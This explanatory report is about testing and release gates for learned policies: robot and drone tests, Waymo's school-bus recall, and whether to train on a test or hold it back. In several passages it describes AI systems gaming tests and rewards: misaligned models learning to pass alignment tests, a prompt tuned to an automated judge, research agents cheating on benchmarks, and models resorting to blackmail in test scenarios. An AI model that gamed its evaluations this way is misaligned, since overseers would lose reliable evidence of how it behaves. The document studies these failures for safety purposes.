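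The developers first run a modest number of existing policies, called the tuning policies, on every case. RPOSST then builds a short test, a few cases with a weight for each, through a simulated game against an opponent. The opponent looks for a tuning policy that the short test scores badly wrong. It can also vary how much each case counts in the full suite, because developers may later change their priorities. In a racing game, for instance, designers might decide to tolerate more driving off the track. RPOSST adjusts its weights over many rounds to limit the largest scoring error the opponent can find.

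The parameters k and N control how much the game emphasizes large errors. In each round, the algorithm draws N combinations of a policy and a set of case weights, and counts only the k with the largest errors. With k = 1 and N = 100, it minimizes error on roughly the worst 1% of combinations, and with k = N, it minimizes the average error. As N grows with k/N held fixed, the objective becomes the CVaR of the test's error, the same measure that robust training applies to returns.

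The drone table is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the full suite weights calm, gusty and storm flights equally, which gives full scores of −40 for A, 60 for B and 66.7 for C. A test with only calm and storm flights, and about 35% of the weight on storms, gives −41.4, 61.4 and 66.5. These are all within 1.5 points of the full scores, so the testers can drop the gusty flights. The best test with a single kind of weather is off by 120 points for A.

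Suppose a later policy returns 95 in calm weather, −200 in gusts and 0 in storms. Its full score is −35, but the short test gives it 61.4, the same as B. None of the tuning policies had a weakness in gusts alone, so the algorithm kept no gusty case for the short test. Morrill and colleagues' guarantee covers a new policy only if it is a mixture of the tuning policies, and they recommend a varied tuning set that includes unskilled policies, such as versions saved during training.

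In tests of RPOSST, a few cases were enough to identify good policies in a toy racing game, in records of poker competitions and in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. But RPOSST is meant for ranking policies and preserves an average, so a gate that requires a policy to pass every case still has to run every case.

### Tests on physical robots

A simulator may also rank the candidates wrongly. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, trained a humanoid robot to walk in simulation and took 13 versions of the policy from after the reward had levelled off. They ranked the versions by how well each stepped in place on the real robot, then checked how well scores from simulation predicted that ranking. The training reward correlated negatively with it. Scores from an ordinary simulator test and an adversarial one both had correlations below 0.25, where 1 means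 the same order and 0 means no relation.

Their alternative uses the simulator results to compute the worst average reward over all distributions within a chosen distance of the simulated one. At the best distance, this raised the correlation to 0.55. That is encouraging but uncertain, because there were only 13 policies and the best distance was found by comparison with the real ranking, which a developer would not have. Khor and Weng also claim to prove that the worst-case score never ranks policies less reliably than the plain simulator score. But they infer that an error shrinks because its upper bound shrinks, which doesn't follow.

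Testing on the real robot avoids this problem, but the result can depend on the person who runs the test. *RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a service that lets researchers run their policies over the internet on ten real robots. A human tester places the objects before each run. In the team's experience, the measured success rate of one policy on one task could change from 0% to 100% between test runs, even with the same objects.

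One study compared three groups of testers on two tasks to find out how much the tester affects the results. Experienced testers, who had collected the training demonstrations, tried to place the objects as they had for the demonstrations. Newcomers had only the written instructions. The third group had developed the policies and wanted good results. The developers recorded higher success rates because they noticed where the robot tended to succeed and kept putting the box there, in a way that still looked random. The newcomers' results were the least stable because they didn't know how much to vary the positions and sometimes chose easy or hard ones by accident.

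The service now shows the tester a saved photograph over the live camera image, and the tester moves the objects until the two match. Yakefu and colleagues report that results vary less with this method than with experienced testers. Because the starting positions are fixed, policies could overfit to them, although the team has not yet seen this happen.

They also propose a blind procedure for comparing policies. The tester arranges the scene, a computer picks one of the policies at random, and the tester watches without knowing which one is running. A tester can still make the scenes too easy, but this helps all the policies alike. The procedure is therefore more reliable for choosing between two policies than for deciding whether a policy meets an absolute threshold, such as 95% success.

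### What a pass covers

Passing a test is evidence about the conditions tested. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* provides a way to record those conditions. It lists five things that can change: the starting state, dynamics, reward, observations and implementation of the policy. The implementation would change, for example, if engineers compressed a network to fit on a drone's computer. The taxonomy also distinguishes between changes from training to deployment, changes during operation, and combinations of the two.

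Five sources of change and three timings give 15 kinds of shift, or 93 if several sources can change together. No suite will cover them all, and strong results on one kind don't establish robustness to the rest. None of the published studies that the taxonomy classifies tested a change in the observation mechanism or in the policy's implementation.

A careful claim for the drone might therefore be that, at 95% confidence, this version crashes on fewer than 0.1% of simulated flights when the storm is present from take-off and all sensors work. The claim would not cover a storm that arrives mid-flight. The robot-arm results in the first section suggest that this distinction matters.

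### Waymo's gate and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, has published its release method in some detail, and US government documents record a fault that the method failed to catch. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, describe a review that combines the results of all the company's tests with engineering judgement. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, turn this review into twelve criteria. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) adds that the company applies the criteria before safety-relevant software updates, as well as before entering new areas or introducing new vehicles.

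| Part of the gate | Waymo's version |
|---|---|
| Distribution tested | The vehicle, driving conditions, cities and fleet size planned for the release |
| Definition of failure | Collisions by severity, broken road rules, improper stops and other measures |
| Threshold | Targets fixed before each review but not published with the criteria |
| Confidence level | A judgement about each result, with no published figure |
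| Consequence of rejection | No release, or a release with limits on conditions, mileage, cities or speed of rollout |

No criterion formally outranks the others. Favarò and colleagues say that one failing indicator seldom blocks a release by itself, though single events have done so. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. This process is looser than a gate with one threshold. The board can respond to problems that no formula anticipated, but it can also excuse a bad result, and outsiders can't check whether a release met its targets.

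In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars also have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After the release, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and they drove on while children might still be crossing. The features had not caused this problem before, so it was a regression fault, meaning a failure after an update in a situation that the system had previously handled.

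The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo dates the first known incident to 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that stopped on the same day, then steered around the front of a bus and passed close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo found the cause that month and installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. It counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault, and in December it recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles.

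Ordinary test driving might not have exposed the fault before release. The fleet was covering about two million miles a week, so 12 citations in about nine weeks is roughly one per 1.5 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about 4.5 million miles of representative test driving for a 95% chance of at least one citation. Violations were probably more common than citations, so fewer miles would probably have been enough to see one, but staged school-bus stops would still have been far more efficient. Waymo's criterion for road rules provides for scenario tests and for success rates per encounter. Those tests may have had no case that triggered the new prediction, or the results may have fallen within the target, but the published documents don't show which.

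The incidents continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car stopped for a bus that was loading students and asked a remote human assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. A test of the driving software alone might have counted this as a success because the car stopped and asked, so the gate needs to test the software and the assistant together.

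Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its fix had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations. Human drivers set a low standard here, so the cars could meet that threshold and still break the law. The decision also depends on how failure is defined. The recall concerned cars that stopped or were stopping and then moved off too early, but in its request for information NHTSA also counted passing a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm, so a company can remove one cause and still fail the regulator's broader test.

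Waymo also declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend its service in school districts, but it did narrow the conditions of use for two other faults in 2026 while it worked on a repair. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps because its software could drive into standing water on faster roads, and it restricted freeway driving because cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways. Those limits are equivalent to keeping drone policy A on the ground in storms.

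In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the school-bus fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo responded that it has received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

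Both statements can be true if the later incidents mostly fell in the winter. The absence of citations between April and early November is also evidence, because the 20 or so school weeks in that period would have produced about 27 at the autumn 2025 rate and mileage. But citations depend on enforcement, and a car can pass a bus without getting one. A firmer estimate of the failure probability would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed.

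## Whether to train on a test or hold it back

Developers who can score how a policy handles storms can either reject policies that score badly or add the score to the training reward. The second option looks less wasteful because it discards no finished policies. The main objection is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A storm score is a proxy for safe flight, and training may raise the score without making the flying any safer.

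AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, have debated this choice in detail. It matters more to them than to a drone company because a capable model could learn to behave well on tests and badly elsewhere.

### Rejecting failures or penalizing them

Suppose that developers have a long list of training ideas, and that 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that pursues what the developers intend. 90% of aligned models pass the developers' test, and 90% of misaligned models fail it. Suppose also that a small change to the parameters of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while leaving it misaligned.

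If the developers penalize failing the test during training, training will favor small changes that remove the penalty. For a misaligned model, the smallest such change is learning to get around the test. Almost every model then passes, but perhaps only 10% of them are aligned, the same share as before. This is a plausible guess but unproven, since nobody can be sure which path training will take.

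The alternative is to leave the training objective alone. The developers pick an idea at random, train a model, and test it. If it fails, they discard it and try another idea. Under the assumptions, 100 of every 1,000 models are aligned, and 90 of those pass. The other 900 are misaligned, and 90 of those also pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Since 18% of models pass, the developers need an average of 1/0.18, or about 5.6, training runs to get one that passes.

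A 50% chance of alignment is still poor, and the result depends heavily on the starting numbers. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, rejecting models that fail raises the chance of alignment from 1% to 2%. With the original numbers, adding a second, independent test as good as the first would raise the chance from 50% to 90%, but it would take about 11 runs instead of 5.6. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because it requires that a misaligned model that passes the first test is no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the second.

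### How much rejection can distort the result

Rejection is also a form of selection, so it too can favour policies that game the test. But there is a limit to how much. Suppose that a gate passes a fraction p of all candidates. For any type of policy,

share among accepted policies = share among candidates × (chance that this type passes) / p

The chance of passing is at most 1, so a gate that passes a fraction p of all candidates can multiply the share of any type by at most 1/p. If policies that game the test start at 0.1% of candidates and the gate passes 10%, they can make up at most 1% of the accepted policies, even if they all pass. This limit of 1/p is also the average number of candidates that developers have to train for each one they accept, which is ten in this example.

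This protects developers only against types that start out rare. If 15% of candidates game the test and the gate passes 10%, all the candidates it passes could be ones that game the test. If a very strict gate passes one candidate in 1,000, the limit rises to 1,000, and policies that started as 0.1% of candidates could make up everything that gets through.

The same limit appears in earlier work on quantilizers, a design by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as what people would do, ranks them by a proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. With q = 10%, its expected cost is at most 10 times that of acting from the trusted distribution. This bound holds because no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution,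 which Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*.

Carey also tried the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. Agents that fully optimized those rewards gamed all three. A car that earned reward for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. A hopping robot that earned reward for leaning forward leaned until it fell over, and a pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce forever. Policies that imitated only the top-scoring human demonstrations did better than these optimizers on every task. But they clearly beat policies that imitated all the demonstrations only on the hopping robot task, and only when they imitated only the top 1% of demonstrations.

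*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that when q can be adjusted, tightening it seems to improve performance while the risk grows, and failure may then come suddenly. Developers who raise a gate's threshold face the same danger, because the accepted policies will have better test scores whether or not they are better policies.

Gradient training, which makes many small changes to a network's parameters, has no comparable limit. Each change can build on the last, so behaviour that an untrained policy would show once in a billion episodes can become routine. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that for language models, picking the best of n answers multiplies the frequency of any kind of answer by at most n, while parameter updates can make very unlikely behaviour common. Wahi also cautions that the method that can change behaviour most isn't always the one that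 does most harm. A small change is enough to exploit an evaluator's error close to the model's usual behaviour, and a large one may lead to behaviour that the evaluator scores correctly.

The limit on how much rejection can raise the share of gaming policies also weakens once failures guide the next attempt. Suppose developers keep the best tenth of their policies, train variations on them and test again. If the variations pass the same way as the originals, each round can multiply the share of gaming policies by 10. Three rounds could take that share from 0.1% to 100%. Developers who study each failure and design the next run around it may also produce kinds of gaming that never occurred among the original candidates.

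This can happen without any change to a model's parameters. Wahi describes a revision to a language model's instructions that had it use an automated judge's preferred vocabulary. The revision raised the share of the model's explanations that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but did not change its precision at identifying defects, which was its actual task.

### When training on the test is the better choice

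A published reply to the case for rejection accepts its arithmetic but disputes one assumption, that training on the test leaves the share of aligned models where it was. Training on a test may make the test less informative and also produce more aligned models. Developers should care about the combined effect, which is easiest to see with odds:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

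In the rejection example, the odds before the test are 1 to 9 and the ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives even odds, or 50%. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of aligned models to 60% but makes the test useless, because every model passes. The ratio falls to 1 and the chance of alignment stays at 60%, which is higher than 50%. The next table shows what share of aligned models would be needed to match the 50% from rejection.

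| Ratio after training on the test | Share of aligned models needed |
|---|---|
| 9 (no damage) | 10% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 1 (useless) | 50% |
| 0.5 (misleading) | 67% |

The share could plausibly rise that much. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fool a test that a finished model could fool easily. If early values tend to persist, rewarding good test results then could steer the model towards real alignment, even if the same reward would only teach a finished model to pretend. Developers who instead use such a test to reject models may also do better to apply it early, for the same reason.

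According to the reply, it also may not matter much that a small change would let a misaligned model pass, because the rest of the training objective affects the outcome too. If the rest of the objective already favours misaligned models that fail over misaligned models that pass, a small bonus for passing may change very little. If it favours neither, the bonus could push many models towards passing while misaligned, which is the risk described in the original argument.

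Training on a bad test can also reduce the share of aligned models. For example, if a test rewards models for confessing few mistakes, a model that never admits any can do well more easily than a mostly honest model that still makes some.

The reply is right that neither policy is always better. But once the test is useless, its results look the same whether 60% of models are aligned or 10%. Developers can find out which is true only by using another measure they haven't trained on. The 60% example therefore supports training on one test only if developers have another in reserve or a strong independent reason to expect the improvement.

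### Small budgets and shared failures

Few developers can afford to train and discard large models indefinitely. With a pass rate of 18%, there is a 55% chance that none of three runs passes. If none does, the developer must either release nothing or release a model that failed, which in this example has only about a 1% chance of being aligned. A developer who can afford only one or two runs gains more from raising the share of aligned models than from preserving the test.

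Developers can also make better use of a reliable test than rejecting models one at a time. They could apply it to cheap trial runs first, then leave the training ideas that work poorly out of the expensive run. This gives up some of the protection of the 1/p limit, because test failures now influence what they train next.

Training ideas may also succeed or fail together, since they tend to come from the same people and use the same data and methods. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Developers who keep going until a model passes will get a pass in both cases, so the overall chance that the accepted model is aligned is still 10%. The number of earlier failures matters a great deal here:

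| Failures before the first pass | Ideas succeed independently | Ideas all succeed or all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

The last column assumes that the test's errors are independent from one model to the next. Real training ideas probably fall between the two columns, so a model that passes after many failures deserves less trust than one that passes on the first attempt. Developers could account for this by setting a maximum number of attempts before they start.

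### What an accepted policy costs

For ordinary engineering decisions, a simple formula covers much of the choice between a cheap training method with a low pass rate and an expensive one with a high pass rate:

cost per accepted policy = (training cost + testing cost) / pass rate

Suppose a training run with the baseline objective takes 1 unit of compute, a run with a robust objective takes 3, and testing the policy from either run takes 0.2.

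| | Baseline objective | Robust objective |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | 1 | 3 |
| Testing cost | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Pass rate | 10% | 60% |
| Cost per accepted policy | 12 | 5.3 |

The robust objective is cheaper per accepted policy here, although each run costs three times as much, and it would remain cheaper as long as its pass rate stayed above about 27%. If policies trained with the baseline objective already passed 40% of the time, the baseline would cost 3 units per accepted policy and would be cheaper than the robust objective. Expensive tests favour the method with the higher pass rate. At 2 units per test, the cost per accepted policy rises to 30 units for the baseline and 8.3 for the robust objective.

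The formula treats all accepted policies as equally good, which is reasonable only if neither training method used the gate's own cases. Otherwise, some of the 60% may pass by exploiting the test. The formula also omits the harm done by bad policies that pass. In the alignment example, with the same figures for a baseline run and a test, rejection takes 6.7 units per accepted model and 13.3 per aligned model. Training on the test takes 12 units per aligned model if the aligned share stays at 10% and every model passes, but the developers would then release nine misaligned models for each aligned one, compared with one for each aligned model under rejection.

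### Robots that open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how training on a proxy can increase both success and a specific failure. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a neural network that uses eight camera images of an attempt to estimate the chance that the robot carried out the instruction. In a wrong-object failure, the robot doesn't open the middle drawer far enough and pulls the upper one further out.

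The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Over five training runs, the average Robometer score rose by 0.137 on a scale from 0 to 1, and successes and wrong-object failures both became more common. Training on the simulator's record of how far the middle drawer had opened raised the success rate without a clear increase in wrong-object failures. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

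| Starting policy and reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| First policy, Robometer | +10.2 (6.8 to 13.6) | +10.9 (7.3 to 14.5) |
| First policy, simulator's record | +13.9 (9.5 to 18.3) | +1.6 (−2.0 to 5.2) |
| Second policy, Robometer | +8.4 (5.0 to 12.0) | +3.8 (0.8 to 6.8) |
| Second policy, Robometer × verifier | +15.5 (11.9 to 19.1) | −0.6 (−3.4 to 2.2) |
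| Second policy, verifier alone | +15.8 (12.2 to 19.4) | −1.2 (−3.8 to 1.4) |

On the first policy's attempts, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen wrong-object failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. It had looked reliable because successes outscored failures of all kinds 85% of the time, but most of those failures were attempts that achieved very little, which are easy to score.

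Training increased both successes and wrong-object failures because this kind of training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace, which in this task means the average of all attempts. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32. The idealized version of this training multiplies the frequency of each attempt by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. As a rough illustration, if every attempt has the average score of its type and the factor is e^(2 × score), successes rise from 17% to about 30% and wrong-object failures from 14% to about 23%. The observed figures after training were 27% and 25%.

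A gate that measured only the success rate would have favoured the new policy. Detecting the problem would have required a separate count of how often the upper drawer moved. The effect also carried over to a real robot, where each group of policies ran for 120 trials. Wrong-object failures occurred in 8.3% of trials with the starting policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. The last two differ by 14.2 percentage points, with an interval from 4.2 to 25.0.

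Luo and colleagues tried multiplying Robometer's score by the output of a verifier, a small classifier they had trained on attempts labelled by the simulator. They started this comparison from the second policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards, so the results are not directly comparable with those from the first. Success was 7.1 points higher with the product than with Robometer alone (4.4 to 9.8), and wrong-object failures were 4.4 points lower (1.8 to 7.2). The verifier alone did about as well as the product, so adding Robometer had no detectable benefit.

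This result somewhat supports training on a good proxy. The verifier was also an imperfect learned measure, but it gave wrong-object failures a below-average score, and training on it did not clearly increase those failures. Its training examples included attempts by policies that had already optimized learned rewards, which probably helped.

Luo and colleagues turn the explanation into a check that developers can run before training. They run the starting policy, label its wrong-object failures, and see whether the proposed reward gives those failures higher scores than the attempts they could replace. The check correctly predicted the direction in all nine of their main studies, with seven of the predictions made before training. It needed at most 512 attempts, while one training run needed 5,040. It can only detect failures that somebody has thought to label and that the starting policy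 already produces, so it doesn't replace a test held back until the end.

They also found a fix that needs no labels and works for training in simulation. After each attempt, the simulator puts the other drawers back where they started and produces new images for Robometer to score instead, so pulling out the upper drawer earns no credit. From the first starting policy, this raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, with an interval that includes zero.

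### Training on some measures and reserving others

Developers with several measures can use them for different purposes. One proposal from the alignment debate is to train on few or none of them, use others to choose between training methods, and reserve the best for detecting problems the rest have missed. Using a measure to choose between training methods puts less optimization pressure on it than training does, but more than a single final check.

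Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used a similar division in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for ways to train ten faults, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, out of small language models. For each fault, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions, and tried to raise those scores. The researchers then picked one of the leading methods by its score on another benchmark that the agents never saw. Finally, they ran audits in which another AI system held conversations designed to provoke the fault, but they did not use the results to select anything.

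The agents' combined score was the geometric mean of their improvements on the benchmarks, so a method had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero. This makes it harder to succeed by exploiting a flaw in one test. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults, and the selected methods did better in almost all the audits. When the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

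Those audits matter because the agents tried roughly 150 methods per fault, enough for luck alone to inflate the best score, as with the reused suites in the previous section. Chen and colleagues also found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including agents that resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance and others that built training data to imitate a benchmark.

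A test can become a worse measure even if nobody trains on its actual questions, because training on similar ones may be enough. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The test put a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. Training on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model behaved well cut its misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on situations this similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

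The team then trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice, which looked quite unlike the test, where the model itself faces the dilemma. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved the model's test results as much as training on about 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the model did better on a broader alignment assessment. Developers can therefore sometimes train for the property they want and still hold back the test that measures it. Kutasov and colleagues still consider direct training sensible for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one specific trick for getting past a model's safeguards.

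## What happens when discovered failures are fed back into training

When a test exposes a failure, developers can reject the policy or train on the failing case and test again. The second option may take many rounds. Once a failing case enters the training data, it is no longer a held-out test, so each round needs new tests.

### One round of the loop

A careful round has seven steps:

1. Search for conditions under which the current policy fails.
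2. Confirm that each failure is real and that some policy could have avoided it.
3. Group the failures by cause.
4. Change the training data or the uncertainty set to cover those causes.
5. Retrain the policy.
6. Rerun cases that the old policy handled, to look for regression faults.
7. Test the new policy with a search method that played no part in the earlier steps.

Suppose a search on the delivery drone produces 200 crashes. In 40 of them, the simulated wind is too strong for the motors, so no policy could have flown safely and the developers discard those cases. In another 150, the drone loses its satellite signal while hovering and drifts into a wall. In the last ten, it is carrying a heavy parcel and brakes too late. If the developers weighted the remaining 160 crashes equally, about 94% of the new examples would involve signal loss, and the policy might learn little about heavy parcels.

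Researchers usually group failures by how the policy behaved before it failed. In one group of crashes from the fuzzing benchmark by Kang and colleagues, a two-legged robot lost its support at low speed and fell forwards. In another, it failed to recover its posture and fell backwards. Both count as falls, but they probably need different corrections.

The fourth step depends on how the developers train. With the baseline objective, they can add failing cases to the data or make them more frequent. With a robust objective, they can widen the uncertainty set to include the loss of the satellite signal, though this may make the drone too cautious. They can also revise the reward, which the next section covers.

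Regression faults arise because a neural network uses the same parameters in many situations, so a correction for hovering can also change how the drone lands. The overall failure rate can hide this:

new failure rate = old failure rate − share of cases fixed + share of cases newly broken

A retrained policy can therefore fail as often as the old one, but in almost entirely different cases. To detect this, developers have to compare the two policies case by case. To show at 95% confidence that retraining broke fewer than 0.1% of the cases the old policy handled, they have to test the new policy on 2,995 of those cases, chosen at random, and find no failures. The calculation is the same as for a gate that allows no failures.

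### Repairing a walking robot with its own crashes

Kang and colleagues did one round of repair on the walking robot for each of their six search methods. They continued training the already trained policy on 10,000 individual steps from that method's crashes and 90,000 steps from ordinary training. The algorithm was ten times as likely to pick a given crash step as a given ordinary one, so crashes supplied about 53% of the training examples. They then ran all six methods on each repaired policy for another 12 hours.

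They also ran the policies on 1,000 random cases not used in the repair. The original policy failed 16 of them. The table shows how many of those 16 the repaired policy fixed and how many other cases it newly failed. The number fixed was calculated from the study's reported failure and regression rates.

| Crashes used for repair | Change in the same method's later crashes | Held-out failures fixed | New held-out failures | Held-out failures after repair |
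|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | 10 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | −19.5% | 12 | 9 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| G-Model | −14.1% | 14 | 11 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| QDFuzz | −41.5% | 12 | 15 | 19 |

The QDFuzz repair was the most successful when each repair was judged by its own method's later search, with QDFuzz finding 41.5% fewer crashes afterwards. However, the failure rate on the held-out cases rose from 1.6% to 1.9%, a difference of only three cases that could easily be chance. Retraining fixed 12 cases and broke 15. If it were equally likely to fix a case or break one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 70% of the time.

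Every repair fixed most of the original failures but also caused new ones. The repair based on random testing caused twice as many failures as it fixed, and for the other five repairs the two numbers differed by at most three. After the SeqDivFuzz repair, the failure rate was unchanged, but 14 of the 16 failures were new. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the original policy might also pass a borderline case on one attempt and fail it on another. Running the original policy twice on the same cases would show how often this happens.

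The results also depend heavily on which method is used to search for crashes after the repair. Each row in the next table is a repaired policy, and each column shows how much the number of crashes found by one method changed, as a percentage, from the original policy.

| Crashes used for repair | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | QDFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1 | −24.5 | −0.2 | −7.9 | +15.3 | −51.2 |
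| MDPFuzz | −10.7 | −19.5 | −0.7 | −9.1 | +23.5 | −59.3 |
| CureFuzz | +47.8 | +26.1 | 0 | −13.1 | +17.6 | −57.7 |
| G-Model | +27.6 | +15.3 | −2.4 | −14.1 | +17.6 | +2.9 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5 | −6.7 | −2.0 | −11.9 | −11.8 | −79.5 |
| QDFuzz | +15.1 | +30.7 | −1.5 | −19.5 | +22.4 | −41.5 |

After the QDFuzz repair, MDPFuzz found 30.7% more crashes than before and random testing found 15.1% more, so the policy had probably become worse. A developer who checked the repair only with QDFuzz would have seen what looked like a large improvement. A fall in the QDFuzz count is weak evidence that a policy has improved, because QDFuzz found far fewer crashes after almost any repair. This was true even of the CureFuzz repair, after which random testing found 47.8% more crashes.

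The SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz columns deserve little weight. SeqDivFuzz found only 85 crashes in the original policy, so a change of 10 or 20 may be noise. CureFuzz found about 800 every time, perhaps because it abandons a starting point soon after finding a crash there. If so, its count would barely change even if the policy improved. Random testing is the most useful check because it doesn't target any particular weakness and found thousands of crashes. However, the second search began from the same set of starting points as the first, which may be why random testing found fewer crashes after the repair based on its own crashes, even though failures on the held-out cases rose from 16 to 26.

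Only the SeqDivFuzz repair reduced the count for every method, by between 2.0% and 79.5%. Kang and colleagues attribute this to SeqDivFuzz stopping cases that resemble earlier ones, which makes the crashes it collects less repetitive. But QDFuzz also searches for variety, and its crashes made a worse repair set. On this robot, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from about eight kinds of starting condition, while QDFuzz's came from only two but, as the earlier comparison found, showed many more kinds of fall. Variety in starting conditions may matter more for repair than variety in falls, though one robot and six repaired policies are too few to establish that.

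### Collecting robot data where the policy fails

In the walking experiment, the added data mostly recorded the robot's mistakes. Developers of robot arms often have a better option, because a person or a planning program can demonstrate what the robot should have done. Three studies used failures to decide what new training to provide, and they differ in how rigorously they tested the result.

Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for small changes to an object's shape that make a policy fail. Their simulated robot inserted a plug into a socket 96% of the time, but only 25% of the time with one altered plug. They continued reinforcement learning on the original and altered plugs together, which raised success on the altered one to 87.8%. They also printed the altered plug in plastic and ran 40 attempts with a real arm. Success rose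 from 22.5% with the old policy to 90% with the new one, without further training on the real robot.

After Goel and colleagues' first repair, simulated success on the original plug fell to 87.5%. A second repair, for another altered shape, left it at 96%. Their conclusion that the repair preserved performance on the original plug is therefore true only of the second. They tested the repaired policies on the same altered shapes used for training, so the experiment shows that retraining can remove a known failure but not that the policy can now handle other altered plugs.

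*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of wider benefits. The team edited a robot's camera images to show changes such as coloured lighting, rather than testing the robot in every condition. They then measured how far the policy's internal representation of each edited image was from its representations of familiar images. This predicted that blue lighting, a blue table and a different table height would reduce performance the most. The team collected about 100 demonstrations in each of these three conditions and continued training, drawing 80% of each batch from the original data to preserve what the policy had already learned.

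On the real robot, success rates in those conditions became two to seven times as high. They also became two to five times as high under other colours of lighting and background, for which the team had collected no new data, and performance in ordinary conditions improved too. The team compared the policy before and after the extra training, so we don't know how much 300 more demonstrations in ordinary conditions would have helped.

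In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared two methods, giving each the same number of supervised episodes. They noticed that failures are often concentrated in certain starting positions. One of their policies succeeded 86% of the time, and 95% of its failures came from a quarter of the starting positions, so it failed about 53% of the time in that quarter and about 1% of the time elsewhere. Spreading new demonstrations evenly would put three-quarters of the effort into positions where the policy hardly ever failed.

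In each round of the method, the robot first makes 50 attempts without help from fresh starting positions. The operator then returns to positions where it failed, beginning with failures at the earliest stage of the task. The method caps these repeats to allow attempts from positions as far as possible from all those tried so far, which may reveal new failures. The operator takes over whenever the policy goes wrong, and the team retrains the policy on all the data before the next round.

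A correction made after a serious mistake teaches the robot only how to recover. If the robot drops a pen, for example, the correction shows it how to pick the pen up again but not how to avoid dropping it. To teach that as well, the operator finishes the correction, puts everything back and demonstrates the whole task from the same starting point. On a task that required inserting a pen into a holder, the success rate after the first round was 38% with these extra demonstrations and 14% without them. After the second round, the rates were nearly equal, at 47% with them and 48% without.

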